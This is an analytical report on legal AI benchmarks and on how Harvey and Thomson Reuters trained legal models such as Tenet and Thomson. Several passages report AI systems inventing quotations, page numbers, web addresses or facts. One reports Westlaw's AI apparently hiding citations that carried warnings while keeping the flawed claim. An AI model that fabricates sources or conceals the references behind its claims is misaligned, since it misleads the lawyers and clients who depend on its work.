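Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the largest legal research companies, didn't take part. A third company, vLex, agreed to have its product tested but withdrew before publication, as Vals AI's rules allowed. vLex told LawSites that the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise AI tools. LexisNexis had also opted out of an earlier Vals AI report on other legal tasks, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

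Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggests that big brands have more to lose from a published comparison, even if they fall short by a single point. Whether or not this explains their absence, letting companies withdraw tends to remove poor results, so the legal products' average may overstate the industry's performance. Vals AI concluded that proprietary databases make a difference, but it tested three young companies and none of the largest collections, so its evidence on this point is limited.

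### Frontier models with a free database

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test that Vals AI introduced in 2026. Practising attorneys wrote its 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. Every model works in the same harness, with web search, a page reader and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion in its rubric (about nine on average) and every link leads to the authority it names.

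One sample question concerns a Virginia haulage company that leased two refrigerated trailers. The trailers broke down, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the company stopped paying the firm that had financed the lease. Virginia's rules on finance leases require the company to keep paying. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but failed the question because it missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 also failed, because it cited no authorities, although it met every criterion.

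Drozdov and colleagues also ran each model without tools, so it had to answer from memory. Partial credit is the weighted share of criteria met.

| Model | All-pass, from memory | All-pass, with tools | Partial credit, from memory | Partial credit, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
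| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

Models did much better with access to documents. Even GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest of the 13 models with tools, beat the best model working from memory. The strict score may exaggerate the gap, because a model without tools can't check its links, but partial credit also fell by more than 25 points on average when models had no tools.

Answering from memory, Claude and Gemini earned nearly the same partial credit, so they seem to know about the same amount of law. With identical tools, Claude's all-pass rate was twice Gemini's. Drozdov and colleagues observed that the stronger models spent their effort reading and verifying sources instead of repeating searches. The number of searches doesn't separate good models from bad ones, since Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and passed only 15.5%.

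In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because of an invalid or mismatched link. Far more answers lacked something the attorneys considered essential. The link check wouldn't catch a real case cited for the wrong point, so the rubric has to cover that error.

Newer models have done better. On the 17 August 2026 leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the best general model, Claude Opus 5, passed 55.3% of the 208 private test questions, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (49.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48.1%). A single omission fails an answer, but with partial credit Opus 5 scored 90.6%. It took about 31 minutes and cost about $6.76 per question. Its pass rate varied widely by field, with 77% on health law and 41% on family law.

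Every model scored 6 to 17 points lower when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were only slightly harder than average.

### The vendors' own tests in 2026

The leaderboard compares models in a shared harness and includes no commercial research products. *Thomson* (2026) describes testing Thomson Reuters' own model in the same setup, including CourtListener, so this test can't measure what Westlaw adds either. The available product comparisons come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

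Alexander, who works for Thomson Reuters, reports on 50 long assignments, such as assessing an antitrust complaint and writing a memo for the client, that would take a lawyer an estimated six hours each on average. The company's product, CoCounsel Legal, finished each in under eight minutes. Experienced attorneys preferred its answer to the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks, which is impressive if they were impartial. The reported comparison did not include a general model, so we can't tell from it whether Claude or GPT with web search would have done as well.

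GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench* compares the company's own product for in-house lawyers with general assistants on legal research, drafting and other in-house work. GC AI uses the results to improve the product, which beat ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, by 7 percentage points overall. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than ChatGPT. A 7-point lead is weak evidence because GC AI designed the benchmark, though it is in the same direction as the Vals result of 2025.

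### What the licensed database supplies

In legal research, the model identifies the issue, chooses searches, reads the opinions, resolves conflicts between them and writes the answer. The database supplies the documents and information about them. Thomson Reuters emphasises the work of its Westlaw editors, who write headnotes summarising each point of law in a case. The company has maintained these headnotes for over a century. Its citator, KeyCite, warns users when a later decision has undermined a case.

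A headnote separates the holding from the rest of a judgment, a distinction Westlaw's AI got wrong in 2024. A citator shows whether a case is still good law. But a model has to use headnotes and citators properly. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's AI sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software was hiding citations that carried a KeyCite warning while leaving the claim in the answer. If so, it was removing the references a lawyer needed to spot the mistake.

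The gap between models with and without tools also overstates the case for a licensed database, because that gap came from free sources. Frontier models with CourtListener and a web search, but no commercial citator, handled questions about whether a rule was still valid nearly as well as other questions. It is unknown how much a licensed collection would add, because none of these studies tested the same model with a free database and then with Westlaw or Lexis. The best estimate is still the 6-point lead in authoritativeness from 2025, which came from much smaller companies. Tara Waters, who led that study, told Artificial Lawyer that better sourcing might be an easy fix for the AI developers, though she said she could be underestimating the difficulty.

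Developers of general-purpose models are now moving into the legal market. In October 2026 Microsoft added more than 20 legal skills to its Copilot assistant, including contract review and drafting. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) counts Microsoft as the fourth AI giant in five months to build legal products. Such skills can improve how a model carries out a task, but access to a licensed library has to come from a partnership or a connection to another product. Midpage already offers its research through ChatGPT, and Harvey, a legal AI company that began with a custom model, connected its product to LexisNexis in June 2025.

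## Harvey: from a custom legal model to general models and back

Harvey sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments, and it has twice changed course on whether to have its own model. In 2024 it had one that OpenAI trained for it on US case law. In 2025 it opened its product to general models from several developers, and in 2026 it began training open-weight models. The company now has more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026).

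### The case-law model

Harvey's founders, the lawyer Winston Weinberg and the AI researcher Gabe Pereyra, began with an unmodified general model. They had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from landlords and tenants on Reddit, and attorneys said they would have sent 86 of the answers to a client without editing. Case-law research proved harder. The founders say in OpenAI's customer story *Harvey* that they first tried retrieval and fine-tuning through public APIs. Weinberg found retrieval adequate for simple questions in unfamiliar areas of law, but not for finding cases that support an argument, which is what most attorneys want.

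Harvey's founders concluded that general models reasoned well but lacked legal knowledge. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that such models know a profession's facts but can't reason with them. OpenAI then trained a custom model, first on Delaware cases and later on case law from the whole United States. The added data came to about 10 billion tokens.

Harvey showed answers from the custom model and GPT-4 side by side to attorneys from ten of the largest law firms. The attorneys preferred the custom model's answer 97% of the time, usually because it was longer and more complete. A preference this strong probably reflects more than length, but it doesn't show that training was the right solution, because GPT-4 was apparently tested without a case-law search and OpenAI gives no scores for the retrieval systems that Harvey had tried.

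### General models catch up on BigLaw Bench

In August 2024 Harvey published a test of its own. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) explains that the company's lawyers based the tasks on time entries, the short descriptions of work that lawyers write for their bills. One task is to draft board resolutions approving the hire of a lawyer who is related to an officer of the company. Another is to build a chronology from five trial exhibits and point out contradictions. Each rubric awards points for what an answer must contain and deducts points for faults such as invented facts:

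$$\text{answer score} = \frac{\text{points earned} - \text{penalties}}{\text{positive points available}}$$

An answer that earned 16 of 20 points and lost 2 for a hallucination would score 70%. Harvey's system scored 74%, ahead of every general model in the comparison. Its lead was much larger on a separate score for citing sources. When the team told the general models to cite the documents, the models often invented quotations or page numbers.

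Less than a year later, in May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models beat the original system, three of them from companies other than OpenAI. All seven ran inside Harvey's software, which the company had optimised for them. The result therefore shows that Harvey could swap the model in its product for a newer general one, but it does not show that a chatbot could replace the product.

The figures in Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) come closer to that second comparison. Scores for models without Harvey's software rose from about 60% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to about 90% for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The newer models scored 16 points higher than Harvey's 2024 system. In one task, models must list statements that don't count as hearsay under US evidence law and, separately, hearsay that a court admits anyway. Earlier models mixed up or even reversed the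 lists, while most current models get them right, especially with web search.

Some of the improvement may come from legal training by the developers of the general models, since Harvey works with them on the weaknesses it finds. The scores are also weak evidence about the case-law model, because case-law research made up only 8.5% of the litigation tasks, and legal research of any kind made up 13% of the transactional tasks. But Harvey's overall lead on its own benchmark lasted less than a year.

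Harvey pointed out in its 2025 announcement that a system that completes 80% of the work at each of three steps finishes only about half of the whole (0.8³ = 0.51). Most legal assignments have far more than three steps, so Harvey did not conclude that the models were now good enough. Its next benchmark tests these longer assignments.

### The Legal Agent Benchmark

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 criteria written by experts. LAB tests agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. For each task, the agent gets a folder of documents and an instruction of about 50 words, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer. It has to work out which documents matter and produce a finished memo, contract or other piece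 of work.

In one task, a fictional buyer is paying $458 million for a software company. Some of the company's contracts have clauses that take effect when its ownership changes, such as one that ends a licence's exclusivity. The folder holds eight important contracts and other files that may be irrelevant. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. A simple criterion is whether the memo mentions the exclusive licence. Harder ones are whether it adds up the financial exposure and reconciles contracts that define a change of control differently.

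A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or be discovered after the sale. That is a good reason to be strict about a missed contract. But the rubrics also cover severity ratings and formatting, where a supervising lawyer could often correct errors in minutes.

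*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported the first scores on 26 May. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, completing 7.1% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%. Opus took about 22 minutes and cost about $51 per task. Agents that checked and revised their drafts scored 1.5 points higher on average, and agents that skipped the check scored 1.2 points lower. Checking may not fully explain the difference, since a stronger model may be both more careful and better at drafting.

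### Why good drafts fail

A model can meet most of a task's criteria and still get no credit for it. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports a July test in which Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, ran 28 models on 120 private LAB tasks. Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but completed 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen models completed none.

An experiment with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, gives a better idea of how the failures are distributed. In Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the company reports that the model met 91.3% of criteria after training. If a task had 50 criteria, and failing one made it no more likely to fail another, the chance of passing all of them would be

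$$0.913^{50} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1%. In fact the model completed 12.6% of the tasks. Its failures must therefore cluster, with many errors in some drafts and none in others. Part of the difference could come from unequal rubrics, because a task with only 20 criteria would pass 16% of the time at the same rate. But one mistake can also cause many failures. Before training, GLM-5.1 sometimes didn't produce a usable document, which failed every criterion for that document at once. (Clustering only helps a law firm if it can tell which drafts are the clean ones.)

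Grading errors lower the scores too. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that a perfect memo meets, a perfect memo graded on 50 criteria would pass only about 60% of the time. The judge in the GLM-5.1 experiment, GPT-5 Mini, matched the agreed verdicts of two stronger models on more than 97% of criteria. That agreement is good, but it leaves room for a mistake or two per task.

The benchmark also had faults. According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Harvey has since removed from the private set of 120 tasks 17 criteria that no answer could meet. Up to 17 of those tasks had therefore been impossible to complete. The early scores are good evidence that models seldom produced flawless work, but they exaggerate how far the work was from being usable.

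### What training fixed in GLM-5.1

Training by reinforcement raised GLM-5.1's rubric pass rate from 85.3% to 91.3% and its all-pass rate from 5.9% to 12.6%. The test had 180 tasks and about 10,000 criteria, so the model met roughly 600 more criteria than before. Harvey traced many of the corrections to three changes in behaviour:

- The model gave exact figures instead of rounding them in the middle of a calculation (243 criteria).
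- It always produced the required document (185 criteria).
- It stopped inventing some facts that weren't in the files (70 criteria).

In one task, the untrained model loaded more than 200,000 characters from a spreadsheet, failed to create a Word file with its own code and wrote about the wrong acquisition. The trained model searched the emails for a particular phrase, cited the relevant one by date and used the provided tool to make the file. The score rose from 6% to 80%, and the number of tool calls fell from 104 to 42.

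Harvey describes the three improvements as "real legal competence". They would help a lawyer, but none is specific to law, since an accountant's report also needs exact figures, sources and a file that opens. On this evidence, the model mostly lacked practice in careful office work rather than the ability to reason as a lawyer does.

Fireworks AI, Harvey's other partner, hosts and trains open-weight models and had similar success with imitation. It fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on records of earlier LAB runs. The model then completed 15 of 100 tasks for $84, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14 for $954. The one-task difference is too small to show which model is better, but the fine-tuned model cost less than a tenth as much.

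### How Harvey trained Tenet

In August 2026 Harvey announced Tenet, its first model built on open weights. Cost was one motive. Every time Harvey uses a general model for a customer it pays a developer that may also be a competitor, as The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* points out. OpenAI is both a supplier and an investor. Harvey explains the training in unusual detail for a commercial product:

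1. Harvey started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released in July. It used low-rank adaptation, the cheaper form of training.
2. The company assembled about 1,750 simulated client matters from synthetic, public and expert-written material. Each had an instruction, a folder of documents and a rubric. Harvey used no customer data.
3. The model attempted each task eight times, with tools to search the folder, read documents and write drafts. A single attempt could take more than 1,000 turns.
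4. Another model, Kimi K2.6, graded every attempt against the rubric.
5. The training software turned the grades into rewards and compared them within each group of eight, as in DeepSeek's method.

The reward has three main parts:

$$r = a\,\frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}} + b\,(\text{issues solved}) + c\,(\text{perfect score})$$

The last term is 1 if the attempt meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Harvey doesn't give the weights. Suppose they are 0.5 for the share of criteria met, 0.3 for the share of issues solved and 0.2 for a perfect score, and that an attempt solves an issue only when it meets all of that issue's criteria. Four invented attempts at the task about the software company might then score as follows, with advantages calculated using DeepSeek's formula in the last column.

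| Attempt | Criteria met, of 57 | Issues solved, of 9 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 9 | 1.00 | +1.45 |
| B | 54 | 8 | 0.74 | +0.12 |
| C | 54 | 6 | 0.67 | −0.22 |
| D | 40 | 3 | 0.45 | −1.36 |

B and C each miss three criteria, but B's mistakes all concern one issue and C's concern three. Training would therefore make B slightly more probable and C slightly less. A is far ahead because it alone gets the bonus, which pushes the model towards finishing a task completely.

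DeepSeek's formula divides by the group's standard deviation, so when all the attempts in a group score about the same, small grading errors become large advantages. Harvey has the judge grade those groups again. Harvey also slightly rewards shorter documents and, between attempts of equal quality, prefers the one that used fewer tokens.

A further complication is that the model keeps changing while slow attempts are still running. Harvey's method, group sequence policy optimisation, corrects for this by comparing how probable an attempt *y* is under the current model and under the version that wrote it:

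$$w = \left(\frac{P_{\text{current}}(y)}{P_{\text{earlier}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here |*y*| is the attempt's length in tokens. If every token has become 1% more probable, *w* is 1.01. Without the root, a 1% increase per token would compound over 100,000 tokens into an astronomically large number. The software also keeps *w* between a lower and an upper limit, so that no attempt can change the model too much in one update.

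The run used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs for two months. Running continuously, they would have used roughly 216,000 GPU-hours, about twice what the Allen Institute used to post-train the reasoning version of its much smaller Olmo 3. Few law firms could afford such a run.

### What Tenet gained

Fireworks AI gives most of the results below, and the PRBench scores come from Harvey.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
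|---|---|---|
| LAB, tasks completed | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, tasks completed | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions, criteria met | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| Cost per LAB task | $5.62 | $5.92 |

In Harvey's comparison with other models, Tenet came second on LAB and first on LAB Contracts, a newer set of tasks for in-house lawyers. The gain on LAB was about 11 more tasks out of 120. This is probably a real improvement, but 120 tasks are too few to measure its size well. The gain on LAB Contracts was one task out of 50.

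The LAB result also measures progress on work much like Tenet's training. Harvey says the training matters were similar to LAB tasks, and the reward closely resembles LAB's scoring. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* counts 1,749 public tasks, so, judging by the number of training matters, Harvey may have trained largely on the public part of its own benchmark. The test tasks were private and not in the training set, so Tenet can't have memorised the answers, but it had practised on the same format with the same kind of rubric.

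Tests by other companies are therefore more informative about whether the training carries over. The largest gain was about 15 points on APEX Agents, of which 8.7 came with a change of harness and 6.5 from training. Kimi K3 scored 58.8% in Mercor's harness and 67.5% in Harvey's, which Tenet also used. Mercor developed APEX Agents with Harvey and the software company Box, and also supplied data for Tenet's training, so it isn't fully independent.

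Redline Bench is better evidence. Crosby, another legal AI company, designed it to test several rounds of contract negotiation. Harvey ran Tenet in Crosby's harness, which Harvey hadn't used in training. Tenet still scored 6.2 points higher than Kimi K3, so some of what it learned clearly works outside its training setting.

Tenet's gain of 0.8 points wasn't statistically significant on the hard questions in PRBench, which test professional reasoning in law and finance without providing a folder of documents to work through. Tenet also scored roughly the same as Kimi K3 on older tests of legal knowledge and contract reading. Harvey reasonably takes this as a sign that the training did no damage. But it also means that two months of practice on legal assignments made the model better at carrying them out while hardly changing how well it answers difficult legal questions. This may be because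 each assignment came with the documents needed to solve it.

Tenet costs about 5% more per LAB task than Kimi K3 but completes more tasks. Its cost per completed task (cost per task divided by completion rate) is therefore lower, at about $30 compared with $52 for Kimi K3. Neither figure includes the cost of training or of a lawyer's time to identify the fifth of drafts that are complete.

### Harness and training in due diligence

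Harvey has also trained models for narrower jobs, and one of these experiments, on due diligence, separates the effect of training from that of the harness. In due diligence, lawyers review a company's documents for risks before a buyer commits. A single task in Harvey's LAB Diligence can involve 80 million tokens, far more than a model can process at once. None of the frontier models and standard coding agents that Harvey tried met more than 43.8% of the criteria.

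Harvey and the AI company Baseten built a harness in which the main agent treats the documents as data in a programming environment, where it can search and divide them with code. It can then pass sections to sub-agents that each start with an empty context. GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5.1, met 46.1% of the criteria in this harness before fine-tuning. The team then fine-tuned the model on records of its own most thorough runs, which raised the score to 60.1%. Most of the improvement came from delegating more of the reading to sub-agents, which the model had done too little before.

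Training thus added 14 points with the harness unchanged. The harness's contribution is less certain, because the 2.3-point difference compares GLM-5.2 with the best of its rivals, not with GLM-5.2 in an ordinary harness. If GLM-5.2 would have scored lower than that rival in an ordinary harness, the harness added more than 2.3 points. Training also depended on the harness, since a model can't learn to delegate better without sub-agents. Even the trained version missed two in five criteria, too many for a buyer to rely on its memo.

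Another GLM-5.2 model learned to fill in tables from as many as 10,000 documents. As with GLM-5.1, training improved the form of the work more than its substance. The model scored 12.1 points higher than the strongest alternatives on citation quality but only 3.6 points higher on answer quality, at about a tenth of the cost per cell.

For a third project, Harvey and a company called Engram trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to remember a simulated law firm's past matters, about 100 million tokens. The training let the model start in roughly the right part of the archive instead of searching all of it again for every question, as an untrained model does. Harvey reports that the trained model did about as well as leading frontier models at a tenth of the cost per query. Closed files don't change, so what the model learned about them won't go out of date.

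### Outside scores and newer models

Harvey sells the product, wrote both benchmarks and ran most of Tenet's tests. Outside companies also run LAB, but with their own changes, so their results aren't interchangeable. Kimi K3 scored 10.8% on the leaderboard Harvey used for comparison and 12.9% on Vals AI's revised version, while Mercor lists it at 14.9%. That 4.1-point spread is nearly half the gain Harvey reports for Tenet.

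Vals AI's leaderboard of 19 November 2026 doesn't include Tenet, but it shows how quickly other models have improved:

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | $10.55 |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | $0.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | $7.33 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | $4.14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11.7% | $9.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | $19.37 |

If Tenet kept its 9-point lead over Kimi K3 on this version, it would score about 22%, behind five of the models on the list. This estimate is rough because the revised harness includes improvements that Tenet may already have learned to work without. Still, Tenet has probably lost its place near the top in about three months, as Harvey's 2024 system did in less than a year. It also faces competition on price, since Meta's Muse Ember costs about a fiftieth of what Fireworks AI reported for Tenet.

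However, more capable general models didn't always complete more of the tasks in the table. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models available, completed fewer than Kimi K3, and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro did no better than its predecessor. Harvey can repeat its training on another base model, as it did with several models in a few months, but it would have to test whether the new base is better at this work.

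A document that meets the rubric may also contain errors that the rubric doesn't cover. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a revision made with Harvey, gives no credit for a document with a serious hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. Meta's Muse Wonder Full met 95.5% of the criteria but averaged 0.62 serious hallucinations per task, compared with 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher overall, 15.0% to 13.1%, but trailed Muse Wonder Full by 7 points on Vals AI's version. Tenet's published LAB score predates the hallucination check.

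A specialised product, OpenAI's Astra for Law, leads the revised version. It launched in September 2026 and combines OpenAI's general model with an index of US case law, statutes and regulations, according to The News International's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law* (2026). The current version of the product completed 20.8% of the tasks, 5.8 percentage points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is only about seven tasks, and the product may differ from the plain model in more than its index. But the result suggests that a developer of general models can also gain from legal adaptation. The product also puts OpenAI, one of Harvey's investors, in direct competition with Harvey.

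Pereyra told The Next Web that Harvey sends each task to whichever model suits it and that Tenet is one more option, so the company hasn't gone back to relying on a single model. In September, OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described how Harvey was using the new general model to draft legal documents.

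## Thomson Reuters: retraining a general model for law and tax

In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, launched Thomson, a model for law, tax and news. The company trained it by updating all of a general model's parameters, whereas Harvey trained Tenet with low-rank adaptation, which freezes most of the original parameters. The Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups* reports that the company will first use Thomson for high-volume document review in CoCounsel Legal.

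The larger version, Thomson-1.0-Large, started as Qwen3.5-397B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason and follow instructions. It has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token, according to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*. The smaller version started as a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

### Why Thomson Reuters retrained the whole model

The team came from Safe Sign, which Thomson Reuters bought in August 2024. Thomson Reuters (2026) explains that the team chose to build on open weights because it expected capable models to become abundant. Training from scratch would have meant paying to teach a model language and general reasoning when anyone could download one that already had both. The technical report, *Thomson*, adds that further large-scale pretraining no longer improves models much.

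The team also tried gentler training on legal text, including low-rank adaptation, smaller updates and shorter runs. Each reduced forgetting, but the model learned correspondingly less about law. After post-training, none of these versions did better in law or general ability than a model that had not been trained on the legal text. Because full retraining taught the model more about law but increased forgetting, the team needed a way to restore what was lost.

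### How the team measured forgetting

Large models seldom forget in a sudden collapse. A model might keep its mathematics and slowly get worse at following a format, which a test of legal knowledge wouldn't reveal. The team therefore built CapTrack from existing tests of what a model can do, how it behaves by default and whether it follows instructions about form. CapTrack uses only about 10% to 15% of each test's questions, so the team could afford to run it throughout training. If *s* is the score on a test, the change is

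$$\Delta = \frac{s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}} - 1$$

For example, a fall in the coding score from 43.9 to 39.9 is a change of −9%. For the final results, the team ran a fuller set of tests, including some it hadn't used during training.

### Changing the model's values

The first stage dealt with political slant. Qwen scored 51.5 out of 100 on a test of political neutrality, which is awkward for a company that owns the Reuters news agency. The model's new values came from the Public AI Constitution, an open framework that Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* describes as the work of experts from several countries.

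The researchers gave the model two sets of prompts, one that triggered slanted answers and one that didn't. They averaged the model's internal activations for each set, and the difference between the averages gave a direction *v* associated with the slant. They then edited the parameters *W* of selected components:

$$W' = W + b\,(v^{\top}W), \qquad v^{\top}b = -\lambda$$

When λ is 1, the component's output no longer has any part along *v*. Many choices of *b* achieve this, and the team looked for the one that disturbed the model's other predictions least. In an invented example, *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The usual choice of *b* is (−0.6, −0.8), which changes both coordinates. If the model's predictions depend heavily on the second coordinate, *b* could instead be (−1.67, 0), which also removes the slant completely but changes only the first coordinate.

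The team then briefly trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The whole stage took only 210 GPU-hours. To guard against forgetting, it measured how far the edited model's predictions drifted from Qwen's on a broad set of prompts. The team's method reached the same level of alignment as the standard edit with two to five times less drift.

In the team's checks, general ability stayed within a point of its starting value and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. In the final tests, however, the score on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark fell from 70.6 to 56.3, and the pass rate on 11,167 safety prompts fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. Later training reversed most of this damage, which CapTrack had not detected.

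### Mid-training on rewritten legal text

According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026), Jonathan Schwarz, who leads the research team, described the next stage at the launch briefing as training exclusively on the company's own content. *Thomson* describes a broader mix. About a third of the 200 billion tokens came from the company's documents, a third from rewritten versions of them, and a third from general text, code and mathematics, included to stop the model from forgetting. The team and its partner DatologyAI selected all this from over 19 trillion tokens, discarding about 98%.

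The rewriting also helps to limit forgetting. Raw judgments look nothing like the questions and answers used in Qwen's post-training, so training on them can undo the effects of that post-training. In one example, a model turned a court opinion about prisoners facing transfer to another prison into a case study that lists the legal questions, gives the court's analysis and ends with practice questions and answers.

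Even so, mid-training weakened the model's general abilities. The team's remedy was to merge the model with its earlier self by averaging each parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

If a parameter went from 0.50 to 0.70 in mid-training and α is 0.3, its merged value is 0.56. When the team varied the size of the updates, the amount of text and α, heavy training with a small α did best in both law and general ability, so merging after heavy training is not equivalent to training lightly. With the same post-training, a merged model also did better in both areas than one that had skipped mid-training. This controlled comparison is good evidence that training on a profession's text can improve a model. The team plots the gains only in standardised units, so their practical size is hard to judge.

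### Learning from better and worse answers

Fine-tuning on model answers is the usual next step, but the team found that it quickly damaged general abilities, much as Huan and colleagues had found with imitation. It used direct preference optimisation instead, which trains on pairs of answers. For an answer *y* of |*y*| tokens, the method compares the probability under the current model with the probability before this training began:

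$$h(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\ln\frac{P_{\text{current}}(y)}{P_{\text{before}}(y)}$$

Training then lowers the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_{\text{better}}) - h(y_{\text{worse}})]\big) + a\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and *a* are settings. The first term depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the model could reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the worse one fell faster. The second term prevents this by rewarding the model for reproducing the better answer. General examples in mathematics, science and other languages helped to restore abilities that the earlier stages had weakened.

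For much of the legal data, a model read a passage by one of the company's lawyers and wrote a question that the passage answered. Several models then attempted the question without seeing the passage, and a judge that could see the passage identified the better and worse answers.

Other pairs trained the model to choose the rule that decides an issue, which comes close to the separate professional skill that critics think general models lack. In one pair, the issue was whether prosecutors who had allegedly directed a police investigation had immunity. The better answer listed the immunity rules the court had applied, while the worse answer listed rules from the same opinion that concerned other defendants, such as the county.

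The team also trained the model to search before it answered. On a set of news research questions, Qwen had answered without using the search tools 81% of the time, and a typical answer of this kind cited seven invented web addresses. The share of questions answered without searching had fallen to 14% after the first round of preference training, and the second round targeted the remaining cases.

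A search algorithm chose the mix of data for the first round by trying combinations on both the small and the large model. The mix that worked best on the small model did worse on the large one than a mix the researchers had picked by hand, so results from small models don't always carry over to larger ones, even within one project.

### Rewarding supported citations

The final stage used reinforcement learning with the same algorithm as Harvey's Tenet. The team trained the model first on single steps, such as summarising a document, and then on whole research projects using the company's own search tools. This stage still included general reasoning and instruction-following tasks. The team considers reinforcement learning the stage least likely to cause forgetting.

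Judge models supplied many of the rewards. Before relying on a judge, the researchers had it score the same answers several times, and they rejected it if its scores varied too much to separate good answers from bad ones.

To reward accurate citation, a judge splits the answer into claims and checks each against the sources cited in its paragraph. A claim earns 1 point if a source supports it, 0.5 for partial support, 0.1 if it has no citation, 0.05 if the source is irrelevant and 0 if the source contradicts it. An answer about the liability cap might make four claims:

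| Claim | Source | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The governing law doesn't enforce the cap against gross negligence | An appeal decision that supports this | 1 |
| The decision binds the trial court | A guide that partly supports this | 0.5 |
| The later amendment left the cap unchanged | None | 0.1 |
| The customer can also recover lost profits | A real case in which the court held the opposite | 0 |

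The score is the average, 0.4. A separate diversity reward discourages padding. An answer that cites the same source four times, and no others, receives 1/√4, or 0.5.

In the first part of this training, the small model's share of supported claims rose from 47% to 65%, and the share without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%. But the share of claims contradicted by their own cited sources hardly changed, and these are the errors a lawyer is least likely to catch without opening the source.

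### How Thomson compares with Qwen and Claude

All the models below took the tests in the same software, and any tools were the same for every model.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | After value change | Thomson-1.0-Large | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
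| Tax average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| General average | 73.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

Retraining moved Thomson from well behind Opus 4.8 in law to level with it, which is impressive for a model that costs much less to run. However, Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model by then. The Legal Agent Benchmark score must also include partial credit, since even the best models complete only about a quarter of its tasks without a mistake.

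The gain was much larger on long assignments than on legal questions. Thomson beat Qwen by 15 points on the Legal Agent Benchmark, but only by 4.0 on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam and 2.4 on the hard legal questions in PRBench. It scored slightly lower than Qwen on a set of Swiss law exam questions. Tenet's results were similar. Both companies had trained their models on tasks like those in the Legal Agent Benchmark, which involve reading a folder of files and producing a document.

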